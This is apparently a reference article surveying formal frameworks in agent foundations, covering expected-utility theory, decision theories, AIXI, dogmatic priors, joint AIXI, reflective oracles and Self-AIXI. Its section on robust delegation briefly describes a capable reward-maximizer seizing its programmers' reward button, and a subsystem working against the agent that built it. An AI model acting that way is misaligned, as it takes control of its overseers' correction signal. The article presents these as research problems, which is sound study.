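# Formal frameworks in agent foundations and how far their results carry over to one another

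## What agent foundations tries to model, and what it takes for a result to carry over

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study what an agent is and how a system that is itself part of the world can hold beliefs, pursue goals and reason about itself and others. The field has no single theory, and researchers have built different frameworks. Each is a set of mathematical objects and assumptions for defining an agent and proving theorems about it. Much the same words appear across frameworks, such as "agent", "belief", "goal" and "world", but they refer to different mathematical objects. A theorem about beliefs in one framework may therefore be false or meaningless in another.

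Most of these frameworks extend, or react against, an older picture from economics, game theory and reinforcement learning.

### The standard agent

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's history is everything it has seen and done so far. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action for every history. The environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every complete run. A utility function assigns a number to each run, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the runs' probabilities.

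The agent usually does not know which environment it faces. It starts with a prior, which is the weight it gives each hypothesis before observing anything, and revises these weights by Bayes's rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the agent then saw, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. For example, if two hypotheses start at one half each, and a lamp shows green 80% of the time under the first and 40% under the second, one green flash changes the weights to two thirds and one third. Beliefs and goals are separate parts of the agent, and either can be wrong while the other is right. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that has a perfectly friendly goal but leaves a pizza in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address.

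Theorists often judge a policy by its regret, the gap between what it earns and what the best policy would have earned in the same environment. A policy that earns 70 where 100 was possible has a regret of 30. Many guarantees about learning agents also require realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive weight. With several learning agents, this requirement is called a "grain of truth", and it means that each agent must give some weight to how the others actually behave.

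Even without realizability, the agent's prediction loss is bounded relative to that of each hypothesis it considers. If a hypothesis has prior weight *w*, the agent's overall forecast gives any sequence of observations at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The agent's total logarithmic prediction loss therefore exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log(1/*w*), which is three bits for *w* = 1/8, however long the sequence runs. But as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, this bound still allows the agent's beliefs to oscillate forever, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated and its estimates of hidden quantities wrong.

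### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why should an agent maximize expected utility, of all things? The classical argument is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities over a finite set of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
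- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is a probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

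An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique up to a choice of zero point and unit, so *u* and *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, represent the same preferences.

The encyclopedia's holiday example shows where the numbers come from. Somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then offer the person a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble between the other two cities. If the person is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, and independence allows us to substitute the gamble for Bangkok in any larger lottery.

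Each of the axioms can be disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent that strictly prefers A to C but will swap A for B and B for C will then pay a fee to swap C back for A, leaving it with what it started with, minus the fee. Completeness seems harder to defend, since it is doubtful that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty. Independence conflicts with choices that the economist Maurice Allais described. One of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Yet when tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people take the chance of $2,500. This change affects the expected utility of both options equally, so no utility function fits both choices.

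The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later found axioms that imply both a utility function and a probability function, so an agent's preferences determine its beliefs as well. Under either set of axioms, the agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, but neither theorem describes the agent's internal workings.

### Four difficulties for an agent inside the world

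In a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. He is a dualistic agent, which means that he is outside his environment and interacts with it only through observations and actions, in this case by seeing the screen and pressing buttons. The formal model of him is AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable environment. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four overlapping problems.

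Decision theory studies what it means to choose when an agent's choice is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose an agent is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and knows its own program well enough to be certain it will take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it must condition on an event to which it assigns probability zero, so the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. If the agent is slightly uncertain about its choice, the calculation is well defined but not necessarily sensible. For example, an agent that always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects disaster on the right, and keeps turning left for that reason alone.

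Embedded world-models are difficult partly because an agent that is part of the world is too small to store a complete model of the world, including itself. The true world is then missing from its hypotheses, so realizability fails. Self-reference adds a further problem that more memory would not solve. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

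Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals to a more capable successor, or to its own later self. In one example, programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like. Seizing the button earns more reward than working out what the programmers want, so a capable enough reward-maximizer will try to seize it. A different design avoids this by having the agent score the predicted outcomes of its plans with its present scoring rule, which gives no credit to a plan for tampering with the rule. But this design needs a scoring rule that captures what the programmers value, and nobody knows how to write one.

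Subsystem alignment is the same worry about an agent's own parts. An agent that builds houses may create a part whose only goal is to build stairs, and if that part is clever enough, it will work against the whole. The agent may also create such a part unintentionally. If it solves problems by searching a large enough space of programs, the search may find a program that pursues its own goal.

### One game, two decision theories

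The decision problem gets sharper when the world contains a second copy of the agent. The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's move, to cooperate or to defect. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
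| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats them only as a ranking in its general form of the game. Calculating expected utility, however, requires the actual numbers.

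Now suppose both players are copies of one deterministic program with the same input. Their moves must match, so only the outcomes 3, 3 and 1, 1 can occur. Should the program cooperate?

An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act that is the best evidence for good outcomes, weighting each state of the world by its probability conditional on the act. An agent following causal decision theory chooses based on what each act would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* describes several versions. In David Lewis's version, the agent averages over hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on its acts, weighting each by a probability that stays the same whichever act it is considering.

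Let *r* be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. With the payoffs above, evidential reasoning values cooperation at 3*r* and defection at *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*, so it recommends cooperation when *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies, *r* is 1, so cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1. Causal reasoning uses a fixed probability *q* that the other player cooperates, since the agent's move has no effect on it. Cooperation is then worth 3*q* and defection 1 + 4*q*, so causal reasoning recommends defection whatever *q* is.

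Philosophers have disagreed about this since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In that problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take a second box as well. A reliable predictor has already filled the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Lewis, and separately Allan Gibbard and William Harper, observed that the dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure. The main argument for the evidential answer is that people who follow it end up richer. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some of them grant that it would be rational to develop a disposition to cooperate beforehand, but hold that the act of cooperating is still irrational.

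The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem cannot settle the matter, because both sides maximize expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities to assign to the outcomes of an act, and the theorem takes those probabilities as given. The evidential answer also still has the problem with the two bills. If a program is certain of its own move, it gets 0/0 when it calculates probabilities conditional on the other move.

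### Ideal agents and existing agents

Whether a program should cooperate is a different question from whether it will, and frameworks differ in which one they address. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, an essay from the AI alignment community, gives two reasons to want a theory of agency. One is to design an artificial agent that does well in many environments and keeps its goals while modifying itself. The other is to describe existing agents, especially humans, and to infer what they want and how they model the world from physical facts about them. MacDermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, calls models of an ideal agent "normative" and models of agents found in practice "descriptive", and regards the two as increasingly separate bodies of work.

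Normative and descriptive results cannot substitute for each other. Normative results have the form "an agent that meets these conditions reasons well, in this sense", and we can find out only by observation whether any existing system meets the conditions. Allais's examples are good evidence that many people do not rank gambles by expected utility, but they are a much weaker argument against independence as a norm, since its defenders can call the choices mistakes. An accurate account of how a trained network behaves gives no reason to think that it behaves well. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can serve either purpose because it is only an equivalence. One can read its axioms as requirements on a rational agent or as hypotheses about an actual one.

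Moving from how agents should behave to how they do behave requires an extra premise. Levine suggests that because agents with cyclic preferences lose money, competition may over time select for agents that look like utility maximizers. This is plausible, but it depends on someone offering trades that exploit those preferences and on the losses being large enough to matter. Selection theorems try to state such premises precisely.

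### What counts as carrying over

A result carries over from one framework to another when there is a stated map between their objects under which the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion still hold. Even closely related frameworks need an explicit map. Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory averages first over the factors that an act can influence and then over those it cannot, whereas Lewis's assigns a utility directly to each act together with a causal hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two formulas agree if Lewis's utilities can be expanded as averages over the factors the agent can influence.

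Links between frameworks come in three strengths: inclusion, translation and analogy. The grading is this reference's own and not an established one.

Inclusion means that one framework is a special case of another. Levine describes agents that lack the resources for exact Bayesian updating and instead pick, from a limited family of distributions, the one closest to the exact answer. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how badly one distribution approximates another and is zero only when the two are equal. If the family contains every distribution, the closest member is the exact Bayesian answer, so Bayesian updating is the special case with no limit on the family. Any theorem that holds for every family also holds for exact Bayesian updating, but a theorem about exact Bayesian updating may not hold when the family is limited.

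A translation between frameworks is a proved map with a stated loss. Some frameworks write a goal as a probability distribution *g* over observations, with high probability where the agent would like to end up. Levine converts this to a utility function by setting the utility of an observation to log *g*, so that minimizing the expected value of −log *g* is the same as maximizing expected utility. In the other direction, utilities of 1 and 0 for two observations become goal probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Utilities that depend on anything other than observations have no counterpart and are lost. The utility function also leaves out a term, because agents in these frameworks give weight to information for its own sake. With that term present, the scale of the utilities matters. Multiplying every utility by ten leaves preferences unchanged in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but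 here it raises the goal probability of 0.73 to above 0.9999 and makes the agent give relatively less weight to information.

An analogy between two results means only that their ideas are alike. A bound on prediction loss and a bound on regret both limit how far an agent falls behind a benchmark, but the first does not imply the second. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, with no way back. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every day forever, and the other to a room that gives nothing. An agent whose prior gives the truth a weight of only 1/10 chooses the wrong door. It learns its mistake on the first day, and its total prediction loss relative to the true hypothesis stays at log 10, about 3.3 bits, while its regret grows by 1 every day. Realizability already holds in this example, so adding it as an assumption would not turn the analogy into a theorem.

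## AIXI: the agent that weighs every computable environment

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is the standard agent with a specific prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate and more weight to those with shorter programs. Realizability is then a fairly weak assumption, because the true environment only has to be computable. But no computer can run AIXI, and its guarantees about action are much weaker than its guarantees about prediction.

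### The Solomonoff prior

AIXI's beliefs extend a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, produces output beginning with the string *x* when fair coin flips determine its program. A program of *L* bits has probability 2^−*L*, so *M*(*x*) is the sum of 2^−*L* over all programs whose output begins with *x*. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024, and a 20-bit program contributes about a millionth.

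*M* is a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution, so the values of a string's continuations may add up to less than the value of the string, but never to more. Some programs print *x* and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more. They count towards *M*(*x*) but not towards *M*(*x*0) or *M*(*x*1), so those two add up to less than *M*(*x*). If *x*0 gets 50% of *M*(*x*) and *x*1 gets 30%, the other 20% is the probability that the sequence ends at *x*. (In infra-Bayesianism, a semimeasure can instead be read as a set of probability distributions.) This gap will matter for joint AIXI, although Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that most researchers have put up with it for technical convenience, because it seldom matters.

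One can also write the prior as a mixture, ξ, a weighted sum of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Each semimeasure ν has a weight of about 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

We can also approximate *M* itself from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−*L* whenever a program of length *L* prints *x*. The total rises towards *M*(*x*), but we can't compute how far it is from *M*(*x*), because programs that haven't printed *x* may still do so. Functions that can be approximated this way are called "lower semicomputable". Prediction requires the ratio *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). The estimates of both terms can keep rising, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the ratio is only "limit computable",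 which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but we can't compute how close each guess is.

### Domination and the ten-bit example

ξ is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* · ν(*x*) for every string *x*, where *w* is the weight of ν. This property is called domination, and taking logarithms gives the bound on prediction loss from the previous section.

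Suppose a 10-bit program describes the true source of the data. Its prior weight is about 2^−10, so however long the data run, the mixture's total logarithmic loss is at most about 10 bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the program from the start. If the source is deterministic, that forecaster loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most about 10 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most about ten times. Solomonoff proved that if the data are drawn at random from a computable distribution, *M*'s probabilities for the next symbol converge to the true ones with probability 1.

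The choice of universal machine makes little difference here. If a second machine needs 30 extra bits to run the first machine's programs, the 10-bit program becomes at most 40 bits long, and the bound rises to 40 bits. Such results are called invariance theorems.

### Adding actions

An environment also responds to what the agent does, so AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as input and give probabilities only for the percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. A hypothesis ν gives probability ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) to the first *t* percepts when the agent takes the first *t* actions. These hypotheses must be chronological, meaning that a percept cannot depend on later actions. The universal mixture has the same form as before, and it dominates each hypothesis for every sequence of actions. AIXI is a dualistic agent in the formal sense that no hypothesis gives a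 probability to an action.

AIXI then plans with this mixture. If its life ends at step *m*, it chooses the action *a*ₜ that maximizes

Σ over *e*ₜ, max over *a*ₜ₊₁, Σ over *e*ₜ₊₁, …, max over *a*ₘ, Σ over *e*ₘ of (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) · ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each complete future's total reward is multiplied by its probability. The last sum adds these products over the possible last percepts, and the last maximum picks the best final action for each history that could precede it. The calculation then works back one step at a time to the present. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, ten steps give 4^10 futures, or about a million. For an agent with no last step, a discount makes later rewards count for less, so the total stays finite.

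### Why AIXI is harder to compute than its beliefs

Leike and Hutter prove that no version of AIXI is computable. Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. A second program could then simulate it and act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the first departure. This environment is computable, so it has some prior weight *w*. AIXI never departs from its own policy, so it receives 0 forever, and its estimate of its future reward converges to 0. But every percept has matched this environment, so the environment's weight is still at least *w*, and departing has an expected value of at least *w*. AIXI would therefore depart, which is a contradiction.

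For some universal machines, AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not even limit computable. Leike and Hutter give two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, no approximation, however close, will reveal the tie. Second, Hutter's definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, although semimeasures allow the environment to end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever, an agent using this definition chooses the second. An agent that counts every reward it receives, and accepts actions within some small ε of the best, is limit computable.

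Rewards are also optional. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces them with a utility function on whole histories, including histories that end. An optimal policy then exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that differences far enough in the future change the utility very little.

### What AIXI learns, and what it may never try

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, but this result covers only the actions AIXI takes. It may stay wrong about other actions forever, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how severe these errors can be.

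The main construction in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" is the "dogmatic prior". It starts from any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and an environment called "hell". Hell behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior is a new mixture with weight 1/2 on hell and weight ε/2 on ξ. It is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

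An agent that follows π can never learn that hell is unreal, because hell and ξ make identical predictions as long as it does so. With ε = 0.01, hell's share of the agent's belief stays at 1/1.01, or about 99%. Departing from π is therefore worth at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. As long as ξ puts the value of π above 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent keeps following π, even if another action would give a reward of 1 at every step.

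The same change of prior does almost no harm to a predictor. The new mixture contains ξ with weight 1/200, so its total prediction loss is at most log 200 higher, which is less than 8 bits. But the change can fix an agent's behaviour for its whole lifetime, so AIXI has no invariance theorem.

Leike and Hutter describe a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, in which a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, worse than random guessing. In their example with a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something. A short enough horizon removes the problem in the prediction task, because an agent that cares only about the next reward disregards the later rewards it would lose in hell.

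Their other construction, the "indifference prior", applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. The universal machine uses the first *m* bits of each program to scramble the agent's first *m* actions. All scrambling patterns are equally likely, so the percepts do not depend on the actions, and every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

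The reply that such priors are artificial, and that a natural universal machine would avoid them, is more convincing for the indifference prior than for the dogmatic prior. The indifference prior looks artificial, since its machine has no program of *m* bits or fewer. But the number of bits needed to describe the dogmatic prior's machine on an ordinary one grows with the complexity of π, and "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be. Nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural machine, and requiring that it be simple to describe on some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.

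### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI maximizes expected reward under its own prior, by definition. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by the same quantity, an agent's average performance over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If the two priors differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Every computable policy scores close to the maximum under some prior.

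Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment where, once the two choose differently, the first policy's choice gives a reward of 1 forever and the rival's gives 0 forever. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. This dependence complicates the use of AIXI as a reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and call it theoretically well understood. The definition is well understood, but the endpoint is different for each universal machine.

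Strong asymptotic optimality is a more demanding criterion. It requires that in every environment of a given class, the agent's expected future reward converge to the best achievable from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy achieves this for all computable environments, so AIXI, which is deterministic, does not achieve it either. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the result also rules out getting within a fixed margin smaller than 1/4 of the best achievable reward.

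Agents that explore at random can do better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Kim and Lee define an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It predicts the rewards that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random one. They prove that AIQI can get within any chosen ε of optimal in the long run if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards. This grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet because that distribution depends on the agent itself.

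However, asymptotic optimality is a strange goal in a world with traps. In the earlier example of the two doors, an agent that picks the wrong door counts as asymptotically optimal from then on, because it can no longer do any better. And an agent that keeps exploring will sometimes try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous.

### Joint AIXI

All of this keeps the agent outside its environment. The most direct way to put it inside is to stop treating actions specially and let a single predictor model the whole history of actions and percepts. People had often assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) were apparently the first to analyse it in detail, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they call the resulting agent "joint AIXI".

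Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the sequence *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂… and obtains the probability of the next percept by conditioning on everything before it, including the latest action. It then plans as AIXI does, but its actions also change its beliefs. If one hypothesis gave the latest action a probability of 90% and another gave it 10%, conditioning on the action multiplies the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second's by nine, before any percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI, actions alone don't change these weights. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, and Wyeth and Hutter describe it as following a form of evidential decision theory.

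Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover this case. It requires the whole sequence to come from a computable distribution, but the actions, which make up half the sequence, come from an agent that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether the predictor can still learn the environment if an adversary picks the actions.

Their test case is a very simple environment that returns each bit the agent sends as the reward. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this quickly. If a 10-bit program describes the environment, the mixture gives the entire sequence of copied percepts a probability of at least about 1/1024, regardless of the sequence's length or the agent's actions. For joint AIXI, the corresponding probability goes to 0 for some sequence of actions as the sequence grows. The joint predictor therefore does not dominate AIXI's mixture, and its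 prediction loss on this environment is unbounded.

The fault lies in the gap in the semimeasure. Lattimore and colleagues prove this by constructing strings after which *M* gives most of the probability to the sequence ending. For a chosen number *n*, they build a string bit by bit. Whenever *M* gives more than 2^−*n* to the string extended by one bit, they append the other bit, and they stop when neither extension exceeds that threshold. The two continuations of the finished string then have a combined probability of at most 2 · 2^−*n*. But a short program that contains *n* can carry out this process and print the string and nothing more, so the string itself has a probability of roughly 1/*n*² or higher. For *n* = 30, ignoring constant factors, the string has a probability of about one in 900, while its continuations have a combined probability of about one in 500 million. If an adversary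 joins such strings together and uses them as the actions, joint AIXI's predictor will repeatedly give most of the probability to the history ending just when the environment is about to copy a bit.

Even then, the predictor assigns almost all the probability missing from the right bit to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit. This suggests a repair. Solomonoff's normalization divides the probability of each next symbol by the sum over all possible next symbols. If the right bit has 0.30, the wrong bit 0.01 and the end 0.69, normalization raises the right bit to 0.30/0.31, or about 97%. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a computable rule correctly predicts certain bits of a sequence, the normalized predictor's probability for those bits converges to 1, even if the other bits follow no pattern. Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. In any never-ending deterministic environment in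 their class, the normalized joint predictor's probability for the actual next percept converges to 1, whatever the actions are.

The repair adds little computational difficulty. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that the normalized prior is limit computable, and so are the plain prior's conditional probabilities, which any prediction needs anyway. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and whether it extends to environments with randomness is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter think such an extension is unlikely.

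The negative result also has limits, because the action sequence on which the plain predictor fails is adversarial and cannot be computable. A joint AIXI would choose its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. Other proposals, such as reflective oracles and Self-AIXI, avoid the question by making the agent's own policy one of its hypotheses.

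According to Lattimore and colleagues, normalization made no difference to earlier results about prediction because those results assume that a computable distribution generates the whole sequence. That assumption is reasonable for a passive observer, but Joint AIXI generates half of the sequence itself, using a policy outside its own class of hypotheses. A theorem about passive prediction therefore need not hold for an agent that predicts itself.

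## Agents that include themselves in their own model of the world

AIXI gives weight to every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include any environment that contains AIXI. When two AIXI agents interact, neither has a correct hypothesis about the other, so the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth does not apply. Since 2015, researchers have developed versions of AIXI whose hypotheses include agents like themselves. In the most recent versions, an agent's own policy is part of the world it learns about.

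### The grain-of-truth problem

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game who see every move and know their own payoffs. They showed in 1993 that if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight to how the others actually behave, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

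It is hard to find priors that give some weight to the policy the other player actually uses. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies the other might be using, gives each some weight, and computes its best response. Player 1's best response is usually missing from player 2's list. If we add it, player 2's beliefs and best response change, and the new best response may be missing from player 1's list. Adding that one changes player 1's best response again. A solution needs a class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

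John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games no beliefs meet three conditions at once: the players can learn to predict each other whenever both use policies from a given set, the set includes certain simple variations of its members, and each player has a best response in the set. Dean Foster and Peyton Young described games with unknown payoffs in which no learning rule lets perfectly rational players learn to predict each other. Each player's move reveals something to the other, which then changes its behaviour, so predictions of that behaviour fail. Both impossibility proofs depend on their conditions, so they restrict the possible solutions without ruling them all out. Demski and Garrabrant describe the solutions known until recently as quite limited.

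### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will halt. An ordinary oracle cannot answer the same questions about machines that consult it, so questions about those machines require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy in 2015 with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle.

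A query names a machine, an input and a number *p*, and asks whether the machine outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if so, no if the probability is less than *p*, and may answer at random if the two are equal. If the machine might run forever without any output, the oracle picks a value *q* between the probability of outputting 1 and one minus the probability of outputting 0, and answers as if *q* were the probability of outputting 1. For a machine that outputs 1 half the time, 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise never halts, *q* can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

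The oracle must sometimes answer at random because machines can query it about their own behavior. The same problem arises when two machines play matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. Machine A wins if the coins match, so it queries the oracle about whether B shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails otherwise. Machine B wins if the coins differ, so it makes the same query about A and does the opposite. If B's probability of heads were above 1/2, A would always show heads and B would always show tails, a contradiction. If it were below 1/2, A would always show tails and B would always show heads, which is also a contradiction. B's probability is therefore exactly 1/2. A's is too, since otherwise B would always show the same side. The only consistent oracle answers both queries with a fair coin flip, and the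 machines play the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists generalizes this argument to all machines at once. It uses tables that list, for every possible query, the probability that the oracle says yes. Each table determines how every machine behaves, and that behaviour determines which entries are correct: 1 where the machine's probability exceeds *p*, 0 where it falls short, and anything from 0 to 1 where they are equal. Each table therefore leads to a set of corrected tables, and a reflective oracle is a table that belongs to its own set of corrections. A generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, provided that each set is non-empty, that it contains all averages of its members, and that whenever a sequence of tables and corrections converges, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit table. The last two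 conditions depend on the freedom to randomize at equality. Handling non-halting machines also requires the value *q*. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that finite games have equilibria. Demski and Garrabrant note that with reflective oracles, players need no special status, because every agent is a computation with access to the oracle.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate its answers.

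### What AIXI regains with an oracle

Reflective AIXI has the same definition as AIXI, but its hypotheses are the environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can generate. The agent can also use the oracle to compute its own choices. To compare two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1, it builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1 + value of the first − value of the second)/2, and queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than 1/2. Values of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.65, so it takes the first action. Equal values give exactly 1/2, and either answer is acceptable, so ties don't cause the difficulty here that they do in approximating AIXI, where they are one of several obstacles.

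The class therefore contains its own best responses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that a machine with the oracle can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for any lower semicomputable prior over the class. An environment that contains several such agents, even with different priors, is therefore also in the class. The bound on prediction loss still holds, by the same proof, and the agent's predictions, including those about the other agents, converge to the truth along the course of play.

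The guarantees about action depend on whether the players know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) treats both cases. In a known repeated game, the grain of truth satisfies the previously unmet condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, the oracle still supplies the missing hypotheses, but a dogmatic prior can keep a Bayes-optimal agent on a bad policy. Wyeth and colleagues therefore have their agents explore by Thompson sampling. They show that these agents also belong to the class and converge to approximate Nash equilibria in unknown computable environments.

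Wyeth and Hutter think that reflective AIXI may be underappreciated. A limit-computable oracle gives it an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and return its current guess. Nobody has shown that exact AIXI has such an algorithm. But the algorithm has no useful bound on its running time, and the agent remains computationally unbounded, which they call its main serious limitation. They also do not know how it would treat self-improvement.

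### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but when it plans, it simply assumes that it will choose optimally at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its own future behaviour. It has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be running. For each available action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. (A later paper claims that Self-AIXI minimizes free energy, a quantity from active inference.)

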